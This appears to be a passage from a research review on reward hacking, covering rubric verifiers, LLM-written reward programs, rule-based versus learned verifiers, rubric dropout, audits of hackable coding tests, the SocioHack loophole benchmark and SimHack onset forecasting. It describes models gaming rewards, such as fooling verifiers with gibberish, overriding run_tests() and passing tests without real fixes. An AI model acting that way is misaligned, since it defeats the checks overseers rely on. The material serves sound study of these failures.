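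The researchers sorted more than 53,000 wrong credits into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, like the single warning sign above. In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer left unsaid. In the rest, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point. The verifier accepted thousands of partial matches even though the grading instructions required it to reject them. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

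Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require outside judges. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap was narrowest within 100 training steps of the point where the judges' scores peaked. The method can't be foolproof, because Moya and colleagues proved that a training record can look the same whether or not the accepted answers are correct.

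### When the rubric leaves something out

A better verifier did not solve the other problem. The three judges compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier against those from the original model, once with the rubric and once without. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but the original on 78.4% when they did not.

The judges also rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell less with the strong verifier than with the weak one, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

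Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is that rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including a fact, a disclaimer or formatting, and 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. A rubric writer who can list what a good answer should contain still can't list every way an answer might be misleading or beside the point.

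Under the fever rubric, adding a sentence might earn points and never loses any, so a model that is unsure what the rubric contains scores best by including everything. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. This resembles the padding in the access-policy study, where the sufficiency and recall checks also did not penalize saying too much.

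*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that work with images. When a reward included a bonus for visual evidence, models mentioned objects without connecting them to what the image showed.

A dislike of long answers among judges without a rubric wouldn't explain the rise in incorrect claims, although conciseness did fall the most. The model trained with the strong verifier kept improving on HealthBench until the end, but this may not mean that its answers were getting better, because HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, and 76% of their weight is for presence.

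The study has more serious limits. The judges were all language models, though they agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. The researchers also ran each setup only once. They didn't test whether adding more negative criteria would help, so the link to presence criteria is a correlation.

### Reward programs written by language models

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang et al., 2026) catalogues what goes wrong when a language model writes a reward program for another agent in a single attempt. The main test was a set of grid worlds where an agent must complete steps in order, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal.

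They found two common failures and a rarer one. In reward flooding, small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for completing the task. One program gave 0.02 for each step forward, so an agent could collect a full point in 50 steps without getting any closer to the key. The agent walked in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time. In the other common failure, the program contains errors about the environment, such as using one action's code for another. In the rarer failure, the bonuses were too small for the agent to learn from. Only flooding is an exploit in the usual sense, since the other two mostly leave the agent without useful guidance.

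On the harder version of the key-and-door task, agents succeeded 2% of the time without extra rewards and 58% of the time, on average, with a program that a language model wrote in one attempt. Some of these programs worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. The researchers then ran short training trials, gave the model the results along with warnings about these failures, and let it revise its program up to three times. Success rose to 98%.

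Part of the improvement came from the warnings themselves. When the first attempt also included a full description of the environment and general advice on avoiding the failures, the benefit of revision varied between tasks and language models. None of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. With this fuller description, every program used the environment's actions and data fields correctly. The automatic warning for flooding, which was triggered by high reward with low success, was less dependable. In a small rerun of another task, removing it raised success from 71% to 100%, apparently because it had been causing unnecessary changes.

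Eureka, a system from 2023, searches much more widely. In each round it trains agents on several reward programs, then has a language model revise the best one using statistics for each of its terms. The search adds its own optimization pressure because it selects programs by how well their agents score on a measure of success. If that measure has a gap, the search can favor rewards that exploit it.

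*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid robot that was instructed to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. The success test checked only whether the package arrived. When trained with a reward from Eureka, the robot threw the package. Eureka could not detect this because it received only numbers, which can be similar for a thrown package and a pushed one.

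Lee and colleagues' system has a model watch videos of the trained agents and describe what went wrong. In one round, the robot delivered the package by leaning its torso on it. The system revised the program to multiply the reward for moving the package by a measure of contact from both hands, so pushing with the torso alone no longer earned that reward. Isaac Sim's documentation suggests the same fix.

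On four humanoid tasks, this system and Eureka had similar success rates, but a language model that rated videos of the final behavior gave this system 0.70 out of 1 for following instructions and Eureka 0.47. On 12 shorter tasks with a robot arm, the scores were much closer, at 0.95 and 0.87. Watching the videos did not fix a basketball task, where the reward for catching the ball kept discouraging the robot from trying to throw it, much as the arm in 2017 had kept hold of its brick.

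## Whether simpler rewards are exploited less than complex ones

Some of these exploits call for a longer reward, such as one with extra conditions for a stacked brick. Others call for a shorter one, such as a program without a bonus for every step forward. Whether simpler rewards are safer in general depends on what "simple" means, and it has at least four senses:

| Sense | A simple reward | A complex reward |
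|---|---|---|
| Few terms | Speed alone | Speed, clearance and care with parcels |
| Few parameters | A network with 0.6 billion adjustable numbers | A network with 4 billion |
| Sparse | One point on delivery | Points for every meter toward the door |
| Rule-based | A program that compares an answer with the known one | A network trained on people's choices |

A reward can be simple in one sense and complex in another. A score from a neural network is a single term but may depend on billions of parameters. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on a reward that was simple in four senses. It had only two terms, one for a correct final answer and one for the right format. It also weighted them equally, was given only after the model had finished, and had no trained parameters. Because the reward was simple in all these ways at once, R1-Zero's success doesn't show which kind of simplicity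 helped.

### Rules and learned verifiers

DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards for R1-Zero because it had observed that neural reward models were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken more computing power and complicated the process (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). R1-Zero trained on rule-based rewards alone for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

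For the later model R1, DeepSeek also wanted helpful answers to questions that no program can check, so it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. It used preference rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. In its example, the learned reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

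The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called rule-based checks "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". Later evidence shows this claim was too strong. Helff and colleagues' train puzzles used a rule-based verifier, and models got past it by listing the trains. R1-Zero also had the higher exploit rate in the benchmark comparison that *EvalSafetyGap* cites.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, came closer to a controlled test. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same math problems with the same algorithm, and changed only the verifier. The rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of correct ones, usually because of an unexpected format. In some runs, a small language model therefore gave a second opinion on every answer that the rules rejected:

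| Verifier | Best average score on math tests | Did the trained model exploit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0 | No |
| Rules plus an off-the-shelf model | 57.3 | No |
| Rules plus the same model, fine-tuned to verify | 55.6 | Yes, after about 450 steps |

Fine-tuning made the verifier more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But during training the model learned to answer with a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the fine-tuned verifier often accepted.

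Size doesn't explain why only one of the two learned verifiers failed, since both had the same number of parameters. Being learned doesn't fully explain the failure either, since another learned verifier, with 3 billion parameters, gave rewards that stayed close to GPT-4o's judgments throughout training. That verifier gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning. The off-the-shelf verifier may have held up only by luck. In a separate test, meaningless symbols fooled it 24% of the time, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to find this weakness.

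Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the damage from a verifier's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. Rules that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, which slows learning but gives the model little to exploit. Rules that test a stand-in for the goal can accept wrong answers, and language model judges often do.

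One study planted errors in a rule for checking arithmetic. When the rule wrongly accepted answers containing "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the correct rule. When it wrongly accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. A rule with the "python" error can be just one line longer than a correct one and equally readable.

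### Larger reward models

For learned rewards, the evidence tends to favor more parameters. Researchers usually measure how far training has moved a language model by a quantity called KL divergence, K, which is 0 if the model hasn't changed. With d = √K, a common formula for the true reward under reinforcement learning is

true reward = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend partly on the size of the reward model. The true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the slope is zero and the reward equals β · d. If α is 1 and β is 0.30, the true reward peaks at 3.1 when K is about 106. If β is 0.25, it peaks at 5.0 when K is about 403. A small decrease in β therefore allows much more optimization before the true reward falls.

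*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed reward model in place of human judges to measure true reward. Optimizing against larger proxy reward models generally led to a higher peak in true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a related weakness in small models trained on preferences without a separate reward model. They relied more than larger models on simple features such as the length of an answer.

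More recent work suggests that the amount of preference data sets a limit that no reward model can exceed, however large. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, imagine a large collection of possible answers whose quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. People compare M pairs of them, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given question. The average gain in quality over a policy that ignores quality can then be no more than

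σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K in this formula limits the gain because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best answers. The other quantity limits it because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data don't show how good any other answer is. The best of n random draws from a normal distribution is typically no more than about σ · √(2 · log n) above average.

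If p is 1%, the gain can't exceed 3.6σ with 30,000 comparisons or 4.2σ with 300,000, so ten times as much data raises the limit by only 17%. The useful value of K rises from about 6.4 to 8.7, and optimizing beyond that adds risk without raising the limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern with reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter model. Gains grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M at all three sizes. This fits Marklund and colleagues' argument that the important quantity is how much information a reward contains about what people want. Extra parameters can help a model use the comparisons, but they can't add information about preferences that the comparisons lack.

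Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that a larger reward network did not necessarily produce a better robot policy, even with careful tuning. This result does not show that larger networks cause more exploits.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward usually arrives only at the end of a task. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, note that this can leave the model with little to learn from, so developers add intermediate rewards. Each one also gives the model something new to exploit, as with the circling bicycle and the robot arm that held on to its brick. But frequent rewards don't cause exploitation by themselves, since potential-based bonuses can arrive at every step without changing the optimal policy.

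Language model developers can score each step of a model's reasoning with a learned network called a process reward model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a small model was trained directly on such scores, and its accuracy on grade-school math fell from 71% to 31%. Consulting the network only when every attempt at a problem had failed avoided this reward hacking. The result supports using intermediate judgments sparingly, but it can't separate the effect of rewarding every step from the effect of using a learned reward.

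A sparse reward removes the intermediate bonuses but doesn't fix flaws in the final test. The train puzzles gave rewards only for finished answers, and models still found the shortcut. Sparse rewards can also fail because the agent succeeds too rarely to learn, as usually happened on the harder key-and-door task without extra rewards. Such an agent has little chance to exploit the reward, but it isn't useful either.

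### Removing features and leaving them out

Tien and colleagues provide evidence both for and against measuring fewer things. They trained reward networks on pairs of robot trajectories that a program had ranked by the true reward. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target, and the true reward depended only on the arm's distance to the target and the size of its movements. The network also received joint angles and speeds, which were irrelevant.

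The reward network ranked 96.6% of unfamiliar pairs correctly, but the arm trained on it reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% under the true reward. The arm folded itself up and spun because high speed happened to correlate with slightly better performance in the data. Removing all the irrelevant features greatly improved the results, and the arm's performance fell almost linearly with the number left in.

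Another task, in which a robot had to feed a person with a spoon, shows the danger of leaving out a feature that matters. The robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network received everything relevant, but only 4% of the time when the network received no information about the food, because the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon close to the person's mouth. In a third task, scratching an itch, adding a feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred greatly improved performance, although the network already received all the measurements needed to infer this.

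Removing features therefore helped when they were irrelevant, but a designer has to know which ones are. Even that knowledge wouldn't have fixed every fault. In another version of the feeding task, the spoon's position was relevant, but the network learned the wrong rule for it. It treated steady movement in one direction as progress, so it rewarded the robot for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

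These experiments varied the inputs to a learned network. Handwritten rewards have also failed because they left something out. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, researchers wrote policies that made a simulated humanoid hop while facing backward or rock in place. These policies earned about as much reward as the highest-scoring trained policies on tasks called "walk" and "crawl". A designer could add terms for gait and posture, but each new term could also be exploited.

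Missing reward terms don't always do severe damage. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which training on incomplete rubrics lowered performance gradually, while reversing the criteria cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9.

A reward with few terms can still be hard to get right. In Booth and colleagues' grid world, experts had only four numbers to choose, and more than half of them went wrong. Tuning those numbers until one learning algorithm behaves well can also fit them to that algorithm's quirks rather than to the task. The formula stays short, but whether it works then depends partly on details of the algorithm that the formula doesn't contain.

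None of these studies holds the task and the optimizer fixed and varies only the complexity of a written reward. Such an experiment would be hard to design. Rewriting the courier's speed term v as v + c − c makes the formula longer but leaves every score the same, so it can't affect what the robot should do. Adding a term that does change the scores also changes the reward's accuracy. Researchers could write many rewards of each length, match them by how well they rank ordinary behavior, and train agents on all of them. Without that comparison, only examples support the claim that shorter written rewards are safer, and the same is true of the opposite claim. Skalse and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle the question because it applies to both short and long rewards.

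### Linear pay and hidden weights

Economists have studied a similar question about pay. In a 1987 paper, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker who sees results come in over a period and can adjust their effort at any time. Under a quota, the incentive depends on how the period is going, so a salesperson might move January orders into December. A fixed payment per sale gives the same incentive every day. Under particular assumptions about risk and chance, the best contract in their model is a fixed sum plus a constant share of total results.

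The linear contract resists exploitation because it pays the same for each sale whenever the sale happens. Its brevity doesn't explain this, since a quota is about as short and readable. The protection doesn't extend to work that the employer fails to measure, which is the problem the courier's owner has with parcels. In 1991, Holmström and Milgrom showed that strong pay for measured tasks can draw effort away from unmeasured ones, and that a flat wage is sometimes better.

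In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer examined whether an employer can instead reduce gaming by keeping a worker uncertain about the pay formula. In their model, the worker has two tasks and knows which one is easier, but the employer doesn't. A worker who knows the formula can concentrate on whichever task pays better for the effort. A worker who dislikes risk and doesn't know which task will carry more weight divides their effort more evenly, but also bears more risk. This opacity is most attractive when the employer badly needs both tasks done and the worker has only a weak preference between them.

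The courier shows why this may not carry over to artificial agents. Suppose the owner publishes two formulas and tosses a coin after each delivery to decide which one counts:

| Speed and clearance | Reward under 3v + c | Reward under v + 3c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| (2, 2), wanted | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (1, 3) | 6 | 10 | 8 |

A person who dislikes risk would choose (2, 2), which is what the owner wants. A standard reinforcement learning agent maximizes average reward, so random weights are equivalent to their average and the three options are tied. If the coin were even slightly biased, the agent would do best at one of the corners.

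### Rubrics that change at every step

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied a related idea to language models. People can still read the whole rubric, but at each training step the program ignores a random share of its criteria, always keeping at least three. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the program scores all 16 on the same remaining criteria to compare them fairly. Tests always use the full rubric.

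The method targets shortcuts that work on many questions. If many rubrics reward a well-organized answer, a model can learn to open every answer with a bulleted list, whatever the content. With dropout, this habit earns reward only on the training steps where the organization criterion counts.

On average, dropping criteria at random shrinks every answer's lead over the others by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which answers look best. But it adds noise, especially to the scores of answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on one criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored, both leads average 2 points, but the single-criterion lead disappears half the time and the broader one only one time in 16. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why dropout might discourage narrow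 shortcuts, not as an established mechanism.

They trained models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the verifier's score kept climbing to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

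| Subject and model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were similar, so dropout would help much less if a developer could recognize the peak and stop there. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly lower score than dropping none, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good.

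Randomly dropping rubric criteria works less well when some of them overlap. If three criteria repeat the same requirement, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes the requirement only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit, which removes the requirement half the time. They report gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout.

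Nearly all these results come from single runs. In the one setting with repeats, the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, scores for the same method differed by up to 3.1 points. Two runs with ordinary dropout, which drops half the criteria individually, scored 26.2 and 23.1, so the second did no better than training without dropout. Two runs with grouped criteria scored 25.1 and 25.9. The reported 2.8-point advantage for grouping compares the later run of each kind, but in the earlier runs ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are larger than this variation, but most of the medical gains are not.

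Dropout also shortens the reward at each step. Dropping half the criteria leaves about 15 in a medical rubric instead of 30. Yang and colleagues did not train a model on a fixed half of each rubric, so their results can't separate the effect of changing the criteria from the effect of using fewer.

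## Whether reading a reward reveals its exploits in advance

A developer who could foresee an exploit by reading the reward could fix the faulty line before training and would have less need for devices like rubric dropout. But foreseeing an exploit can mean several things, and a reader may manage one of them and fail at the next. For the courier robot's reward, 3v + 2c, a reader could make predictions at four levels of detail:

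| Step | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Existence | The robot will find some way to score well that its owner dislikes |
| Location | The exploit will raise the speed term, because no term protects the parcels |
| Behavior | The robot will throw parcels through doorways to keep up its speed |
| Timing | It will throw at least half its parcels after about 2,000 rounds of training |

Designers who expect an exploit but can't locate it can only watch the trained agent closely. If they know which term causes the exploit, they can change that term; if they know the behavior, they can write a check for it; and if they know when it will appear, they can stop training before then. Reading the reward has already helped with locating exploits. Kalra and Brown found the faulty test in their Beam Rider tree before training, and the weights in a linear reward show which features an agent will push.

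### How many tests accept a wrong answer?

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy is hackable, so a reader who always predicts an exploit will rarely be wrong but won't learn which rewards need work. A useful prediction has to identify the rewards under which bad behavior can score well.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tried this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests for checking proposed fixes. A language model received the bug report, the tests and the start of the reference fix, which is the repair known to be correct. It then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the patches and counted a task as hackable if one of them passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on some input. Some differences are harmless,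 so the last column counts only those on a case that the bug report describes:

| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Hackable on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row used the same tests, so an audit by a weak model can approve many tests that a stronger model would exploit. The rate fell in the last row partly because the model often wrote the correct fix when it couldn't see what to avoid.

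These audits also produce specific exploits, such as a patch that set the required security variables only for the exact file names in the test. But training won't necessarily make an exploit common just because an attacker can write it. Rajan also examined 873 recorded solutions that developers had used to train another coding model because they passed their tests. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. These solutions came from different tasks, so the figure can't be compared directly with the rates in the table.

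Part of the study tested prediction by reading alone. One model wrote new tests to block the exploits Rajan had found, and another read each test and judged whether it would work. Running the code could settle 61 of the verdicts that a test would work, and 30 of those were wrong. The judge considered seven hackable tasks repaired, but only one was. The judge was given both the exploit and the test, so its task should be easier than coming up with an exploit from scratch.

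*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a large training run whose developers had audited the environments before launch. They write that "the real test came during training", when they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Some of these fixes repaired broken tasks, such as problems with no text, rather than exploits. In some environments, the answer was available outside the reward. One exposed the official fix in the project's version history, and reading the tests would not have revealed this.

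### Rediscovering loopholes in 72 rule systems

The largest test of location and behavior uses regulations, which, like readable rewards, define measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, they took real regulations with documented loopholes and removed the amendments that later closed them, keeping those amendments as an answer key. Another 20 are synthetic, with planted loopholes of ten general types. The last 20 keep the underlying rules and loopholes of the synthetic ones but set them in invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

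A language model reads the rules, its role and a list of what earns or loses points, then writes a plan to score as highly as possible, without being asked to find loopholes. A second model, the simulator, translates the plan into actions from a hidden list, applies fixed hidden rules about their consequences, and adds up the points. After each round, the system writes a patch for every loophole that succeeded and adds it to the rules. Plans that violate a patch earn nothing. Other plans earn more for ranking higher within their round, plus a bonus if they beat the best score so far.

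Training used ten rounds of six plans for each rule system. The researchers gave three methods without training the same budget of 60 plans. The table shows the share of amendments in the answer key that matched at least one plan, where a match means that the plan exploits the loophole the amendment closes:

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, 60 plans at once | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
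| Untrained model, shown new patches each round | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Untrained model, combining and altering its best plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Trained model | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

The first row is the closest the study comes to testing what reading a reward reveals. The model read the rules and the scoring, got no feedback, and still found more than half of the loopholes that regulators later closed. The trained model found 7.5 percentage points more on the historical set, and more of its plans matched some amendment (91% compared with 84%). On the planted sets, training did no better than the best search without it. An untrained model that wrote enough plans could therefore have found most of the loopholes that the trained model found.

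Training on the historical rules seemed to teach a general skill. The best model from that training beat models trained directly on the planted sets by more than 15 percentage points, although picking the best of several versions inflates this margin. Four other open-weight models trained the same way recovered 46% to 52% of the historical amendments.

One plan can match several loopholes, so these percentages don't show how many separate ideas the model had. In the airline system, a traveler earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. One plan from the trained model recommended hidden-city ticketing, which means buying a cheaper ticket that connects through the city you want and skipping the last flight. It also advised carrying only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final stop, and keeping frequent flyer accounts separate from such bookings. The plan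 matched nine of the ten amendments.

A language model classified each pair as a match or not. It agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs, and its errors included both false matches and missed ones. The answer key is a greater limitation, because it contains only loopholes that regulators noticed and closed. A plan that exploits an undiscovered loophole counts as a miss, so the study can't measure what share of all loopholes a reader would find.

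### Reading or remembering?

Travel writers, lawyers and journalists have described many of these loopholes in detail. A model that proposes hidden-city ticketing may have derived it from the fare rules or repeated it from its training text. Only the ability to derive loopholes from the rules would help with a new reward that nobody has exploited yet.

The fictional set gives some evidence that the model wasn't mainly relying on what it knew about real schools and agencies. It has the same structure and loopholes as the synthetic set but removes the familiar institutions, which should have lowered the model's score if it depended on that knowledge. Instead, the untrained model's recall with 60 plans rose from 44% to 61%, and the trained model's barely changed. But the model could still have recognized the planted loopholes in an unfamiliar setting, because they came from a list of types that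 researchers had described for decades, such as splitting one case into several to raise a count.

This comparison also can't rule out that the model remembered the loopholes in the historical set, since those exact loopholes are public. Liu and colleagues report that, in the drug patent system, the model found loopholes during training in the same order that real reforms addressed them. It began with repeated 30-month delays to generic drugs, which Congress restricted in 2003, and went on to settlements that pay a competitor to wait, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. It then found practices that only proposed bills would restrict. They present this as the model replaying the history of reform and extending it. Memory would also explain the pattern, since public writing covers both the old reforms and the proposed bills.

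The advantage of training doesn't settle the question either, because all the methods in the table started from the same model, and training may have made it better at using what it had already memorized. A useful comparison would be to ask the untrained model to list every loophole it can for each regulation. The researchers asked it to "find a loophole", but used the answers only to measure how often it refused. A stronger test would use rules whose loopholes became known after the model's training data ended.

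### Writing an exploit without recognizing it

A reader can also describe an exploit without recognizing it as one. When the researchers asked the trained model to judge the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. It was reliable when a plan had obvious legal or ethical wording, but it often missed plans that relied on unclear procedures or on how several institutions interact. A developer who used this model to review its own plans would have approved most of the loopholes.

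The model was also poor at predicting scores. The researchers paired plans written for the same prompt, one that had earned points and one that hadn't, and asked the model which would score higher. It chose correctly 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, and tended to favor whichever plan came first. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that training exploited the rules rather than the simulator's biases. It also shows that a reader can tell little about a plan's score when the consequences of each action are hidden. Similarly, the courier robot's owner has difficulty predicting its behavior without knowing the building.

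Loopholes weren't easy to close even when they were known. Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the historical systems by up to 20, which delayed the first successful loophole but left the share of loopholes found largely unchanged. A larger penalty has no effect on a plan that never triggers it, and the airline plan included advice for avoiding detection. Penalties may work better when the exploit itself triggers them.

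Patches often banned the wording of a plan but left its mechanism available. In five systems, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The drug-patent system accumulated 58 patches, and the model found 64 distinct loopholes in it. Many later plans scored poorly but kept the same exploit in more compliant-sounding language. A designer who patches a rule therefore has to predict how the agent will respond to the new version.

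### Predicting when an exploit will take over

The sudden changes in behavior that Pan and colleagues reported showed why the timing of reward hacking is hard to extrapolate. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to predict that timing before training begins. They recorded 325 training runs in which small language models solved programming problems, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's answers exploited the reward.

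The runs covered two known loopholes. In one, the prompt tells the model that a function called run_tests() will check its solution, but doesn't show the function. The model can write its own version that accepts anything. In the other, the model can pass by memorizing the few examples in the problem. Both rewards take one line:

reward = 0.5 if the code compiles + 3 if it passes the real tests or the weaker check

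Anyone who reads this formula and knows what the weaker check does can identify the exploit. But they couldn't have predicted the timing of the onset from the formula alone, because runs with the same formula reached it at very different times, depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and how many answers the model wrote for each problem.

For example, suppose 1% of a model's answers to a problem exploit the reward. If the model writes 16 answers, there is about a 15% chance that at least one is an exploit that training can reinforce. If it writes 64, the chance is 47%. In the experiments, hacking often started earlier when the model wrote more answers per problem, but a higher rate of hacking before training didn't reliably make it start earlier.

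SimHack models these dynamics without training a language model. For each problem, it keeps three probabilities: that an answer is correct, that it exploits the reward, or that it does neither. It draws a batch of simulated answers, B, and updates the list of probabilities, S, roughly as follows:

new S ∝ α(B) · S + β(B)

The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and the term β adds new ones, including those that arise when exploiting one problem changes how the model answers others. The researchers estimated both from earlier runs, then simulated each new training setup 100 times to get a range of possible onsets.

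In the main test, SimHack used ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters to predict the median onset in eight setups for a model with 4 billion. Its predictions were off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted order of the setups had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real order. Five real runs of each setup gave worse estimates, with an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because repeated runs of the same setup vary so much. One setup had zero error for both methods, probably because its runs never reached the onset and were all assigned the final step instead. Without that setup, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

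These predictions can help delay hacking. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four orders for the problems, and hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than under four standard orders. Putting the easy problems first, a common practice, made hacking become dominant sooner.

SimHack can do this only because someone has already found the loophole, written a program that detects it, and recorded runs on the same set of problems. It forecasts when a known exploit will spread but cannot find a new one. The memorizing experiments also show that a behavior's early frequency can be a poor guide to whether it will spread. Before training, many of the answers that passed only the examples were ordinary mistakes, and answers that clearly hardcoded the expected outputs were much rarer, but hardcoding eventually dominated.

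### What experts miss in six features

People may have an advantage over language models in reading a reward, because they know what they want from it. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) asked 14 robotics experts to set the reward weights for a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. The reward was a weighted sum of six features: speed, control effort, position in the lane, closeness to other cars, closeness to obstacles, and leaving the road. The experts had ten minutes to get to know the features, then revised their weights over four rounds as new road situations appeared.

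He and Dragan wanted to find the situations that would expose a bad set of weights soonest. Their method treats the expert's weights as evidence about the true reward, but only for the roads the expert has seen. It keeps many candidate rewards that fit this evidence and proposes the road that should narrow them down most.

The courier example shows how a new environment can do this. In the usual building, where v + c can be at most 4, rewards of 3v + 2c and 2.1v + 2c both send the robot to (3, 1), so the owner can't tell which weights are better by watching it. In a building where each unit of speed takes away 1.25 units of clearance, 1.25v + c can be at most 4. There, the first reward sends the robot to (3, 0.25) and the second sends it to (0.8, 3). An owner who sees both results will know at once which is worse.

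The experts' final rewards led to fewer violations on unfamiliar roads when this method chose the situations than when they were chosen at random or to favor the most crowded roads. A violation meant failing one of seven checks, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Some of the most useful situations looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. In others, it passed all seven checks but narrowly missed another vehicle, and the experts rated these among the clearest failures.

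The reward was readable to the experts, who knew all six features and had chosen the weights themselves, but they still needed to see the car in the right situation to find out what those weights did. Nobody asked them to predict failures before watching, so the study doesn't show how many they could have foreseen.

Muslimani and colleagues' spacecraft study has the same gap. The researchers measured how well the trained agents landed, not what the participants expected, even though the participants all had advanced degrees and received a description and code for each feature.

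### Knowing the weights and knowing the behavior

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) tested understanding more directly by comparing ways of explaining an agent's reward to people. As the number of features grew, people understood the reward less well and reported a higher workload. Showing them the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, though full or nearly full information also increased their workload. Summaries that grouped the details were the next most effective and reduced the workload for complex rewards. These results support short rewards only on the narrow point that people understand them better.

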